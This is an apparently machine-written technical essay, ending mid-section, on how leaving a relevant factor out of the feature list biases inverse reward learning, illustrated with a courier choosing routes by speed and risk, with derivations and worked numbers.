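# Inverse reward learning with an incomplete feature set: how much behavioural error results

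## Inferring a utility function from behaviour with a fixed list of features

Inverse reward learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The learner looks for a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, under which the agent's choices make sense. Economists study much the same problem under the name revealed preference. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning and usually trace it to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

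People can often do a task well without being able to state what they are optimising, which is one motive for the work. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Although Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, they doubted that they could write down exactly how to weigh these against each other.

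Researchers usually make the search for a utility function manageable by fixing a list of features, or measurable properties of a situation, in advance and inferring only the weight of each one. If the list omits something the agent cares about, no set of weights is right, including the one that fits best. The size of the resulting error in behaviour depends on many things besides the omission itself.

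For example, a courier who crosses a city every day can choose among several routes, and likes fast routes but dislikes accident risk. A learner has the courier's log, which records the speed of each route but nothing about accidents. Speed is on the learner's list of features, but accident risk is an omitted factor, meaning that it affects the courier's true utility and is not on the list.

### The decision problem and its linear utility

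A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a task in which choices have consequences over time. It has a set of states (the junction where the courier is waiting, say), a set of actions (the street to turn into), and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The remaining parts are a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ below one that makes later steps count for less, and a reward function $R$ that gives the utility of being in each state.

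A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in every state. Its value is the discounted total reward it collects on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best policy for a given reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from a policy or, more often, from a sample of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions).

The feature map $\phi$ turns a state into a list of $k$ numbers, and the weights $w$ say how much, and in which direction, each number counts:

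$$R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s).$$

For the courier the true $w$ has a positive entry for speed and a negative one for risk. The value of any policy then takes a very simple form. Abbeel and Ng substitute the linear reward into the definition of value and pull the constant weights out of the average:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

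The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature. If the courier's whole day is one choice of route, these are the average speed and the average risk of the routes taken. If $\phi$ contains everything the agent cares about, two policies with the same feature expectations are worth the same to the agent, however differently they behave.

With a separate feature for every pair of state and action, $w\cdot\phi$ can represent any reward (Abbeel and Ng). But longer lists require more data. In Abbeel and Ng's grid-world tests, the learner needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which features mattered. This is a reason to keep lists short, and short lists leave things out. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still treats a known feature map with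 linear weights as the standard assumption, but the list may now come from other sources. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) allows for features that an engineer writes by hand, that a program learns, or that a language model proposes from a description of the task.

### Two ways to fit the weights

Abbeel and Ng's own method uses the identity $V=w\cdot\mu$. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's, that policy must be worth nearly as much to the demonstrator as the demonstrator's own policy, whatever the true weights are. The procedure runs as follows.

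1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrator's trajectories. This estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, $\mu_E$.
2. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weight vector, of length at most one, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop.
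5. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the collection and go back to step 3.

At the end, some mixture of the collected policies, with a lottery at the start of each run to decide which one to follow, has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$. Call it $\tilde\pi$. With true weights $w^*$ of length at most one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

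$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of features and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. In a driving simulator, the method reproduced each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights the method finds need not be the true ones, because the guarantee covers only performance.

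It also covers only the features on the list. Suppose the list includes speed but not safety, and the courier always takes a safe road of middling speed. A learner can match the courier's average speed by taking the same road or by alternating between a dangerous expressway and a slow back street. Both match the logged speed equally well, but the courier would not consider them equivalent.

Even with a complete list, feature matching leaves a choice open, since many policies can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it by taking the distribution over paths that matches the observed features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution gives a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ the probability

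$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\,w\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

This agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β is a constant called the inverse temperature, set to one here. Paths with higher utility are more likely, and paths with equal utility are equally likely. An assumption about how utility produces actions, such as Boltzmann rationality or exact optimality, is called a behavioural model.

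Fitting then becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. Write $\tilde f$ for the average feature totals in the data. The average log-likelihood is $w\cdot\tilde f-\ln Z(w)$, and differentiating $\ln Z$ brings down the model's own average of $f_\zeta$, so the gradient is

$$\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\,f_\zeta ,$$

observed features minus expected features. The learner starts from some weights and computes how often the modelled agent would visit each state. A backward sweep adds up the exponentiated utilities of everything that could follow from a state, and a forward sweep turns those sums into visit frequencies. If the modelled agent collects too little of a feature, its weight goes up; if too much, down. The log-likelihood has no false summits, so the climb ends at the best fit, and there the two sets of feature totals agree. Both recipes therefore finish by matching features, and both can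 match only the features they have.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a real version of the courier. They took GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and assumed that the drivers were trading off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance "and other factors". Their 22 features were counts of road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On trips held back from the fitting, the most likely path under the model overlapped with the driver's actual path for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a baseline that assumed drivers take the quickest route. A learner that uses only speed can evidently predict much of a driver's route, but these figures don't show how well it captures the driver's preferences.

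### Direction and length of the weights

Multiply every weight by the same positive constant and the value of every policy grows by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays put. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. Reverse the sign of every weight, on the other hand, and the ranking turns upside down. What settles the ranking is the direction in which the weight vector points. (Two different directions can occasionally give the same ranking. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this happens only through certain bookkeeping changes, such as potential shaping, that move reward about without altering the difference in value between any two policies.)

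The length of the weight vector affects how consistently a Boltzmann-rational agent acts on its ranking. With inverse temperature $\beta$, the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{\beta\, w\cdot f_\zeta}$. Only the product $\beta w$ appears, so doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. Villin and colleagues use this to work out the effect of assuming the wrong noise level. To a learner that makes this mistake, the demonstrator looks exactly like one with the assumed noise level and weights that are proportionally longer or shorter but point in the same direction.

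A small fitted weight on speed could therefore mean that the courier cares little about speed, or that the courier cares a lot but chooses carelessly. Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention. They either fix $\beta$ and let the length of the weight vector vary, as Ziebart and colleagues in effect do, or fix the length of the true weight vector at one.

### Three yardsticks

How good an inferred utility function is depends on its use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes copying a skill from learning what a person values. Fictitious preferences are acceptable for copying if they help, but they are a serious problem for learning values. The first use is worth splitting further into predicting what the agent will do and acting on the agent's behalf, because a utility function can serve one and fail the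 other.

For understanding preferences, the yardstick is **directional error**, the angle between the true weights $w^*$ and the recovered weights $\hat w$:

$$\theta=\arccos\frac{w^*\cdot\hat w}{\|w^*\|\,\|\hat w\|}.$$

The plain distance between two rewards would be a poor substitute for the angle between them. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and rank every policy alike, or arbitrarily close together and rank them in opposite orders. The angle avoids both problems because it ignores length. To compare vectors of unequal size, we set the entry for each omitted factor in $\hat w$ to zero. A learner who records only speed can only recover a vector that points up or down the speed axis, so its directional error cannot reach zero, however long the log is.

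**Prediction error** suits forecasting. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's action probabilities $p$ to the fitted model's probabilities $q$, averaged over the states the agent visits:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a p(a|s)\,\ln\frac{p(a|s)}{q(a|s)}\Big].$$

Prediction error is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and it is zero only if the model and the agent agree in every state the agent visits. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The first, $\sum_a p\ln p$, does not depend on the model, and the second is minus the average log-likelihood. A maximum-likelihood fit to the agent's actions therefore minimises only prediction error and, given enough data, makes it as small as the feature list allows.

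For acting on the agent's behalf the relevant quantity is **regret**, the true utility lost by following the policy $\hat\pi$ that is best under $\hat w$ instead of the policy $\pi^*$ that is best under $w^*$:

$$w^*\cdot\mu(\pi^*)-w^*\cdot\mu(\hat\pi).$$

Villin and colleagues judge their learned rewards by this difference, with a bonus for randomness added to each value. Inverse optimisation, the branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed solutions, uses measures similar to the last two. *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (2020) lists both a prediction loss, which is the squared distance between the agent's actual and predicted actions, and an estimate loss, which is regret for a single decision. Convenience also affects which loss people minimise. According to *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect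 Information* (2015), a loss based on predictions best suits a forecaster's purpose, but a loss based on suboptimality is easier to compute.

Different measures of error can disagree badly. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, but it is badly wrong about what the person wants, and an assistant acting on it would keep supplying boring tasks forever. A wrong model can also lead to no regret. If the fastest street in a city is also the safest, a learner that considers only speed sends the courier down the right street, even though it is wrong about what the courier values.

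Only prediction error can be measured from behaviour alone, by testing predictions on choices left out of the fit. Measuring the other two requires the true weights. Abbeel and Ng could score their grid-world policies because they had generated the rewards themselves. They had no written-down true reward for the driving styles, and they reported no such score for them.

### What separates an omitted factor from other troubles

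*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) represents missing features with a matrix $A$. The true utility is linear in $\phi(s)$, but the learner receives only $A\phi(s)$. In the simplest case, $A$ keeps some of the features and drops the rest. The paper's example is a human driver who thinks in terms of high-level properties of the traffic, while the car that learns from the driver has distance sensors and cameras. The learner is misspecified because the true utility lies outside the set of models it can fit.

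The data may omit a factor that the agent saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If blood pressure is deleted from the records, a conventional fit implies that B is the better treatment and that the doctors err a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues distinguish this from partial observation, where the decision-maker did not see the quantity either. They also link it to omitted-variable bias in econometrics, in which the weights on recorded variables absorb part of the effect of an unrecorded one.

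The doctors look irrational in the truncated records, so it is easy to mistake an omitted factor for a wrong behavioural model. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a behavioural model is wrong when the true reward is among the candidates but the assumed link from reward to action is mistaken. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last. After watching her put it off for six days, an observer who assumes she is optimal apart from random noise will be confident that she does not care about the task, while one who allows for hyperbolic discounting, an outsized preference for the immediate over the slightly later, will never conclude this. The first observer's error comes from the behavioural model, since the list of things Alice cares about is complete. Separating the two faults from behaviour alone is hard. Skalse and Abate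 cite results by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that infers the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data with a bias towards joint simplicity.

A feature on the list can still have an unreliable weight if the demonstrations provide little information about it. In one of Merker and colleagues' examples, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a bystander. The robot then shows the person two trajectories that differ in exactly that distance and uses their preference to determine the weight. If a factor is missing from the list, the same question can do harm, because the learner can only account for the answer by changing the weights of other features.

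Finally, some utility functions cannot be told apart from the available behaviour. Amin and Singh divide these cases into harmless differences of representation, such as measuring in dollars or cents, and real differences that don't affect behaviour in one environment but would in another. Villin and colleagues give the example of rewards in states the agent cannot reach, which no number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can reveal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing behaviour under the same reward but sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount rates narrows the set of possible rewards, and Villin and colleagues choose environments for that purpose. In their maze experiments, one version of the method reached with 20 demonstrations the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100.

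Those experiments gave every state-action pair its own feature, so the true reward was always among the candidates, and new environments could only rule out alternatives to it. A learner that records speed but not accidents cannot represent the courier's dislike of accidents. Logs from a hundred cities would reduce its uncertainty about the weight on speed, even if that weight were a poor one.

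## What the fitted weights become when a relevant factor is left out

If the learner keeps collecting the courier's logs indefinitely, its estimated weight on speed will converge, but not necessarily to the courier's true weight. The limit depends on how speed and accident risk are correlated on the city's roads.

### The limit of a misspecified fit

Maximum likelihood minimises prediction error, but with a short log it does so only roughly, because it averages over the trips that happened to take place. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, supplies the remaining step. As the log grows, the average over recorded trips approaches the average over the agent's true behaviour, by the law of large numbers. The fitted weights therefore approach

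$$\hat w=\arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\ln\frac{p}{q_v}\Big],$$

where $p$ stands for the agent's choice probabilities and $q_v$ for those of the model with weights $v$. If the true utility is among the candidates, the smallest possible divergence is zero and the fit ends at the true weights. Otherwise some set of weights usually still comes closest, and statisticians call these the pseudo-true weights.

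The econometrician Halbert White made the result standard. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), he credited Berk and Huber with first raising the question and warned that the limit may not equal the true value of the parameter a researcher cares about. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the pseudo-true value "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification" and adds that this can be dangerous if the scientific parameter was something else. That risk applies when a learner is used to infer what the courier values.

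A model's average log-probability on held-out choices depends on both how far the model is from the agent and the entropy of the agent's own behaviour (how varied the choices really are). Because nobody knows that entropy, even a good score doesn't show how far the best-fitting model is from the agent. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues report an average of −6.85 for held-out paths under their model and −7.91 under a rival in which drivers weigh up each turn separately. If these are natural logarithms, the first model is about 1.06 nats a trip closer to the drivers. But the −6.85 reflects both the drivers' real variety and the effect of anything missing from the 22 features, such as stress, and the recorded trips aren't enough to separate the two.

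### The averages that a Boltzmann fit reproduces

For a Boltzmann-rational model, the pseudo-true weights are the best-fitting ones, and they make the modelled average of each included feature exactly equal to the observed average. This holds whatever the learner left out, because it doesn't require the data to come from such a model.

Transport economists know this from models of travel choice. Bierlaire, in *Maximum likelihood estimation*, derives it for decisions with different sets of alternatives. Let $x_{ink}$ be attribute $k$ of alternative $i$ in decision $n$, let $y_{in}$ be one for the chosen alternative and zero for the others, and let $P_n(i)$ be the modelled probability. Then the best fit satisfies

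$$\sum_n\sum_i y_{in}\,x_{ink}=\sum_n\sum_i P_n(i)\,x_{ink}\qquad\text{for every listed attribute } k.$$

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) proves the corresponding result for tasks in which actions have uncertain outcomes. There the model randomises only over the agent's actions, and the matched features are discounted totals over a whole trajectory.

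For example, the doctors treat low blood pressure with A and everything else with B. If the records contain only the treatments, a Boltzmann fit sets the utility of B $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ above that of A, which gives B a probability of 75% for every patient. This exactly matches the actual share of patients who receive B. But blood pressure fully determines the doctors' choice, so the prediction error is $0.25\ln 4+0.75\ln\tfrac43\approx 0.56$ nats per patient.

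Two demonstrators with the same averages on the listed features get the same fitted weights, however else they differ. *A Tractable Pseudo-Metric on Non-Parametric Exponential Statistical Manifolds via SPD Geometry* (2026) states more generally that the closest member of an exponential family depends on the true distribution only through its feature averages. If one courier studies accident maps and another ignores them, but their routes have the same average speed, a learner that records only speed will fit the same weight to both.

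The property is specific to this pairing of model and criterion. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) points out that when another divergence replaces Kullback-Leibler and the family changes to suit it, matching averages does not in general characterise the best fit. The property also requires that finite weights can match the averages. If the courier always took the fastest road, the fitted weight would grow without limit.

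Ziebart and colleagues concluded from the matching that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator "regardless of the actual reward weights". This conclusion, like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, covers only the listed features.

### Deriving the bias

How far the included weights move can be worked out for a single choice from a very large set. Split the feature map into listed features $\phi_1$ and omitted factors $\phi_2$, both measured as deviations from their average over all available trajectories. The agent chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to

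$$\exp(w_1\cdot\phi_1+w_2\cdot\phi_2),$$

and the learner fits $\exp(v\cdot\phi_1)$. Write $\Sigma_{11}$ for the covariance matrix of the listed features across the available trajectories, $\Sigma_{22}$ for that of the omitted factors, and $\Sigma_{12}$ for the covariances between the two groups ($\Sigma_{21}$ is its transpose). These describe the options on offer, before anyone has chosen.

Let $Z(w)$ be the average of $e^{w\cdot\phi}$ over the options. The gradient of $\ln Z$ is the vector of average features that an agent with weights $w$ collects. If the features are jointly Gaussian across a very large option set, then

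$$\ln Z(w)=\tfrac12\,w^\top\Sigma\,w ,$$

and the average features are simply $\Sigma w$. The agent's average on the listed features is therefore $\Sigma_{11}w_1+\Sigma_{12}w_2$, while the learner's model gives $\Sigma_{11}v$. The fit makes these equal, so

$$\hat w_1=w_1+\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}\,w_2 .$$

The multiplier $\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}$ contains the coefficients from an ordinary regression of the omitted factors on the listed features. Econometricians use the same expression for omitted-variable bias in linear regression, where Theil introduced such "auxiliary" regressions. *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* applies a similar approach to choice models and finds that superfluous variables leave the other estimates consistent, but excluding a relevant one can make them wrong. Superfluous features do increase the amount of data needed.

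A regression also shows where the formula comes from. Split each omitted factor into the part that the listed features predict and a remainder $e$ that is uncorrelated with them. The agent's utility becomes

$$w_1\cdot\phi_1+w_2\cdot\phi_2=\big(w_1+\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}w_2\big)\cdot\phi_1+w_2\cdot e .$$

The fit recovers the whole bracketed coefficient but loses $w_2\cdot e$. The learned weight on speed therefore combines the courier's preference for speed with the courier's preferences about everything unrecorded that tends to come with it.

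Something like this probably happened in the taxi data. Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned weights for turns and road types into seconds, using interstate driving at 65 miles per hour as the standard, and found an extra fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment. The drivers supposedly also cared about safety and stress, which the feature list did not measure directly. If they disliked hard left turns partly because of the danger, that dislike would be included in the seconds assigned to a hard left. These values can be useful for predicting routes, but they would be a poor guide to how much drivers mind the time alone.

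### The prediction error that remains

For any two weight vectors $w$ and $u$ on the same options, the divergence between the resulting choice probabilities is

$$D=(w-u)\cdot\nabla\ln Z(w)-\ln Z(w)+\ln Z(u)=\tfrac12\,(w-u)^\top\Sigma\,(w-u),$$

where the last step uses the quadratic form of $\ln Z$. In words, the prediction error is half the variance, across the available options, of the difference between the two utilities. Here the difference is the lost remainder $w_2\cdot e$. Regression gives its variance, and so

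$$D=\tfrac12\,w_2^\top\big(\Sigma_{22}-\Sigma_{21}\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}\big)\,w_2 .$$

The behavioural error comes only from the part of the omitted factor that can't be predicted from the listed features. It doesn't depend on the true weights on the listed features.

Both formulas are exact in the Gaussian case. For other option sets, they hold approximately when no option is much more likely than another, because $\tfrac12 w^\top\Sigma w$ is the leading term in the expansion of $\ln Z$ for small weights. The linear term vanishes because the features are deviations from their average. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, obtains the same structure for choices between two options: when preferences are weak, the fitted utilities are a weighted least-squares projection of the true log-odds, and the lost divergence is one eighth of the squared residual. The factor of one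 eighth agrees with the one half above because a quantity that differs by $\Delta$ between two equally likely options has variance $\Delta^2/4$.

Xing also tested the approximation on 15,001 human votes between pairs of language models from the website Chatbot Arena. The best single scale of quality lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 predicted by the one-eighth rule, even though the largest log-odds were not small, at about 1.8. The misfit comes from votes that no single scale can represent, which Xing links to uneven attention, so this result tests the approximation but not the effect of omitting features.

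When an agent makes many separate choices from small sets, an omitted factor can also shrink the fitted weights towards zero.

### The courier in numbers

Now give the courier a very large set of routes, with speed and risk measured in standard deviations from the city's average. The true weight on speed is 0.5 and on risk −1. Let $r$ be the correlation between speed and risk across the available routes. With one listed feature and one omitted factor the formulas reduce to

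$$\hat w_{\text{speed}}=0.5-r,\qquad D=\tfrac12(1-r^2).$$

A model that assumes no preferences makes every route equally likely and has a prediction error of $\tfrac12(1.25-r)$, which serves as a baseline for judging the fit.

| Correlation $r$ | Fitted speed weight | Courier's average risk | Modelled average risk | Prediction error (nats) | Error with no preferences (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
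| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.55 | −0.36 | 0.095 | 0.175 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

When speed and safety are uncorrelated, the learner gets the weight on speed right but still predicts badly. Among equally fast routes, the courier picks safe ones, but the model gives safe and dangerous ones the same probability. An error of 0.5 nats means that, for someone who knew both true weights, the evidence against the fitted model would grow by a factor of about 1.65 on a typical trip and about 150 over ten trips.

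At $r=0.5$ the courier's liking for speed and dislike of the risk that comes with it cancel out, so the chosen routes are, on average, exactly as fast as the city's routes overall. The fitted weight is zero, which makes the fitted model the same as one that assumes no preferences, so it does no better. Fitting a courier who chose at random would give the same result.

At $r=0.9$ the fitted weight on speed is negative, even though the courier likes speed, because fast roads in this city are so reliably dangerous that the chosen roads are slower than average. After 10,000 trips the standard error would be 0.01, so the true weight of 0.5 would lie 90 standard errors from the estimate. The prediction error, however, is less than a fifth of its value at $r=0$, so it would take about 53 trips to provide as much evidence as ten did there.

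Not all of that improvement is the fit's doing. The error with no preferences also falls, from 0.625 to 0.175, because the courier's two tastes increasingly pull against each other and the choices become closer to random. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives the identity that separates the two effects. The baseline error equals the remaining error plus the divergence from the fitted model to the baseline, which here is half the square of the fitted weight:

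$$0.625=0.5+0.125,\qquad 0.375=0.375+0,\qquad 0.175=0.095+0.08 .$$

The fit removes 20% of the baseline error at $r=0$, none at $r=0.5$ and 46% at $r=0.9$. Even by this stricter standard, the model with the wrong sign ($r=0.9$) does best, and the model with the correct speed weight ($r=0$) comes second.

In the Gaussian case, the fitted model also reproduces the whole distribution of speeds among the chosen routes, which has mean $0.5-r$ and variance one under both the true and the fitted weights. The model errs only in predicting which route the courier takes among routes of equal speed. An analyst who checked it by plotting predicted speeds against recorded ones would therefore find no error, even at $r=0$.

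The figures depend partly on the Gaussian assumption. In an alternative case, every route is either fast or slow and either dangerous or safe, one standard deviation above or below average on each. Solving the matching condition exactly then gives speed weights of 0.50, 0.10 and −0.34 for the same three correlations, and errors of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.12 nats. The sign still flips, though at a slightly higher correlation. The error, however, stays almost level between $r=0$ and $r=0.5$ before it falls, so the steady decline in the table holds for the Gaussian case and for weak preferences, but not in general.

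### Why prediction can improve as the weights get worse

When an omitted factor is correlated with the included features, their fitted weights absorb its influence. This improves prediction, because the influence is real and the model would otherwise miss it, but it makes the weights less accurate as measures of the included features' own influence.

The effect on directional error follows from the definition. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between $w_1$, the true weights on the listed features, and $\hat w_1$, the fitted ones. Since the fitted vector has zeros for the omitted factors,

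$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|w_1\|}{\|w^*\|}\cos\alpha .$$

The directional error $\theta$ is smallest when $\alpha=0$, meaning the fitted weights point the same way as the true weights on the listed features. Zero correlation achieves this, but in the Gaussian case it also gives the largest prediction error, because nothing then predicts the omitted factor. As the correlations strengthen, with their pattern and everything else fixed, the prediction error falls, but the fitted weights turn further from the direction of $w_1$ unless the bias lies along $w_1$.

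With speed as the only recorded feature, the fitted vector can point in just two directions, so the directional error $\theta$ jumps from 63° to 117° as $r$ passes 0.5. A second recorded feature makes the change gradual. If the log also includes road smoothness, with a true weight of 0.5 and no correlation with speed or risk, the fitted weights are $0.5-r$ on speed and 0.5 on smoothness. For correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the prediction errors are unchanged at 0.5, 0.375 and 0.095 nats, but the directional errors are 55°, 66° and 86°.

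A negative correlation distorts the weights less here. If fast roads tend to be safe ($r=-0.9$), the fitted speed weight is 1.4, which is nearly three times too large but has the right sign. The directional error is 59° and the prediction error is again 0.095 nats. Predictions can thus be equally good in two cities even when the errors in the weights are quite different.

The errors in the weights don't matter to someone who only needs to forecast the courier's routes in the same city, but they can matter when the reward is used elsewhere. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, explain that people infer a reward instead of copying the demonstrator's policy because they don't know in advance where they will use it. The paper therefore measures error by the distance between the inferred and true reward parameters. By that measure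 too, the error in the courier's speed weight grows with $r$, from 0.5 at $r=0.5$ to 0.9 at $r=0.9$.

### When the listed features determine the missing one

At $r=1$ the speed of a route fixes its risk. The remainder $e$ vanishes, and the prediction error is zero. The courier's utility is then

$$0.5\times\text{speed}-1\times\text{risk}=-0.5\times\text{speed},$$

so a model with a weight of −0.5 on speed and nothing else gives every route exactly its true probability. Neither Gaussian features nor small weights are necessary for this. If the omitted factors are a linear function of the listed features on every available option, $\phi_2=B\phi_1$, then the weights $w_1+B^\top w_2$ reproduce the agent's behaviour on any option set. Adding a constant to $\phi_2$ changes nothing, because it raises every utility equally and cancels from the probabilities.

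The relationship between the omitted factor and the listed features has to be linear. If risk grew with the square of speed, speed would still determine risk completely, but a single weight on speed could not represent the curve, so some prediction error would normally remain. Adding squared speed to the feature list would remove that error without requiring any accident records.

In the linear case, observing more trips on these roads could not reveal the omission, because the incomplete model and the true one predict the same choices there. The weight of −0.5 correctly describes how the courier's utility changes with speed when risk rises in step with it. But the courier does not dislike speed, and would choose quite differently in another city where the fast roads were safe.

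## Left-out factors that look like noise in repeated choices

Ice, roadworks and traffic change a road's risk from one day to the next, so a courier who checks conditions before setting out might take the faster of two roads on Monday and the slower one on Tuesday. A log of speeds does not show why the choice changed.

According to *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models*, leaving out a variable can change a fitted choice model through its correlation with the included variables or by altering the random part of utility. The random part changes even without that correlation. Econometricians have studied this effect most closely for choices between two options.

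### Why the weights shrink together

Suppose the courier chooses each morning between an expressway and a back road. Let $x$ hold the differences between them on the listed features, such as speed and smoothness, and let $z$ be the difference in risk. The courier takes the expressway if

$$w_1\cdot x+w_2z+\varepsilon>0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with mean zero and variance one. Economists call this model probit. With logistic noise it becomes logit, which is the same as Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. Let $z$ be normal with mean zero and independent of $x$, and write $s$ for the standard deviation of $w_2z$, the spread in utility that risk contributes.

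A learner who sees only $x$ cannot tell $w_2z$ from $\varepsilon$. Their sum is normal with variance $1+s^2$, so

$$P(\text{expressway}\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1\cdot x}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If the learner fits a probit model with noise variance one, every listed weight comes out too small by the factor $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. That factor is 0.71 for $s=1$ and 0.5 for $s=\sqrt3$. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, credits this argument to Yatchew and Griliches (1985). Its usual name is attenuation bias.

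The inferred weights on the listed features are in the correct proportions, so they give the correct rate at which the courier trades smoothness for speed. The directional error is also as small as it can be when risk is not on the list. Only the length of the weight vector is wrong. A careless courier who is indifferent to risk and has a noise variance of $1+s^2$ would produce exactly the same log, so apparent carelessness can be a sign that a feature is missing.

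Attenuation makes it risky to compare the weights of different agents, because the coefficients alone don't show how much each has shrunk. Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, reanalysed data on the careers of biochemists, in which each published article added 0.074 to the log-odds of tenure for men and 0.034 for women. Paul Allison had suggested that unrecorded influences might matter more for women and so shrink their coefficient. Mood found that the model left 82% of the variance unexplained for men and 89% for women. If the unexplained share for women were also 82%, their coefficient would rise only to 0.037, closing less than 8% of the gap. Attenuation was therefore a minor part of the explanation in this case.

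An omitted factor rarely has a distribution that leaves the noise in the shape the learner assumed. Ruud asked in 1983 when the proportions survive a wrong noise distribution. Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, give two main conditions for choices between two options:

- The distribution of the noise may depend on the listed features only through their total contribution to utility. An omitted factor that is independent of those features meets this condition.
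- The average of each listed feature must change linearly with that total, as it does when the features are jointly normal.

Under these conditions, the equations for the best fit reduce to two, one for the constant and one for a multiplier that all the weights share. Ruud had not shown that the multiplier is positive, and a negative one would have reversed every preference. Chang and colleagues prove that it is positive. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, reports that Ruud himself considered the linearity assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Yes-or-no features such as tolls need not satisfy it.

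### Average effects survive

The effect of speed on the courier's choice depends on the day's risk. If the expressway is covered in ice, a little extra speed makes almost no difference to the choice. Econometricians therefore often report an average partial effect, which is the rate at which the choice probability changes with a feature, averaged over all unrecorded factors.

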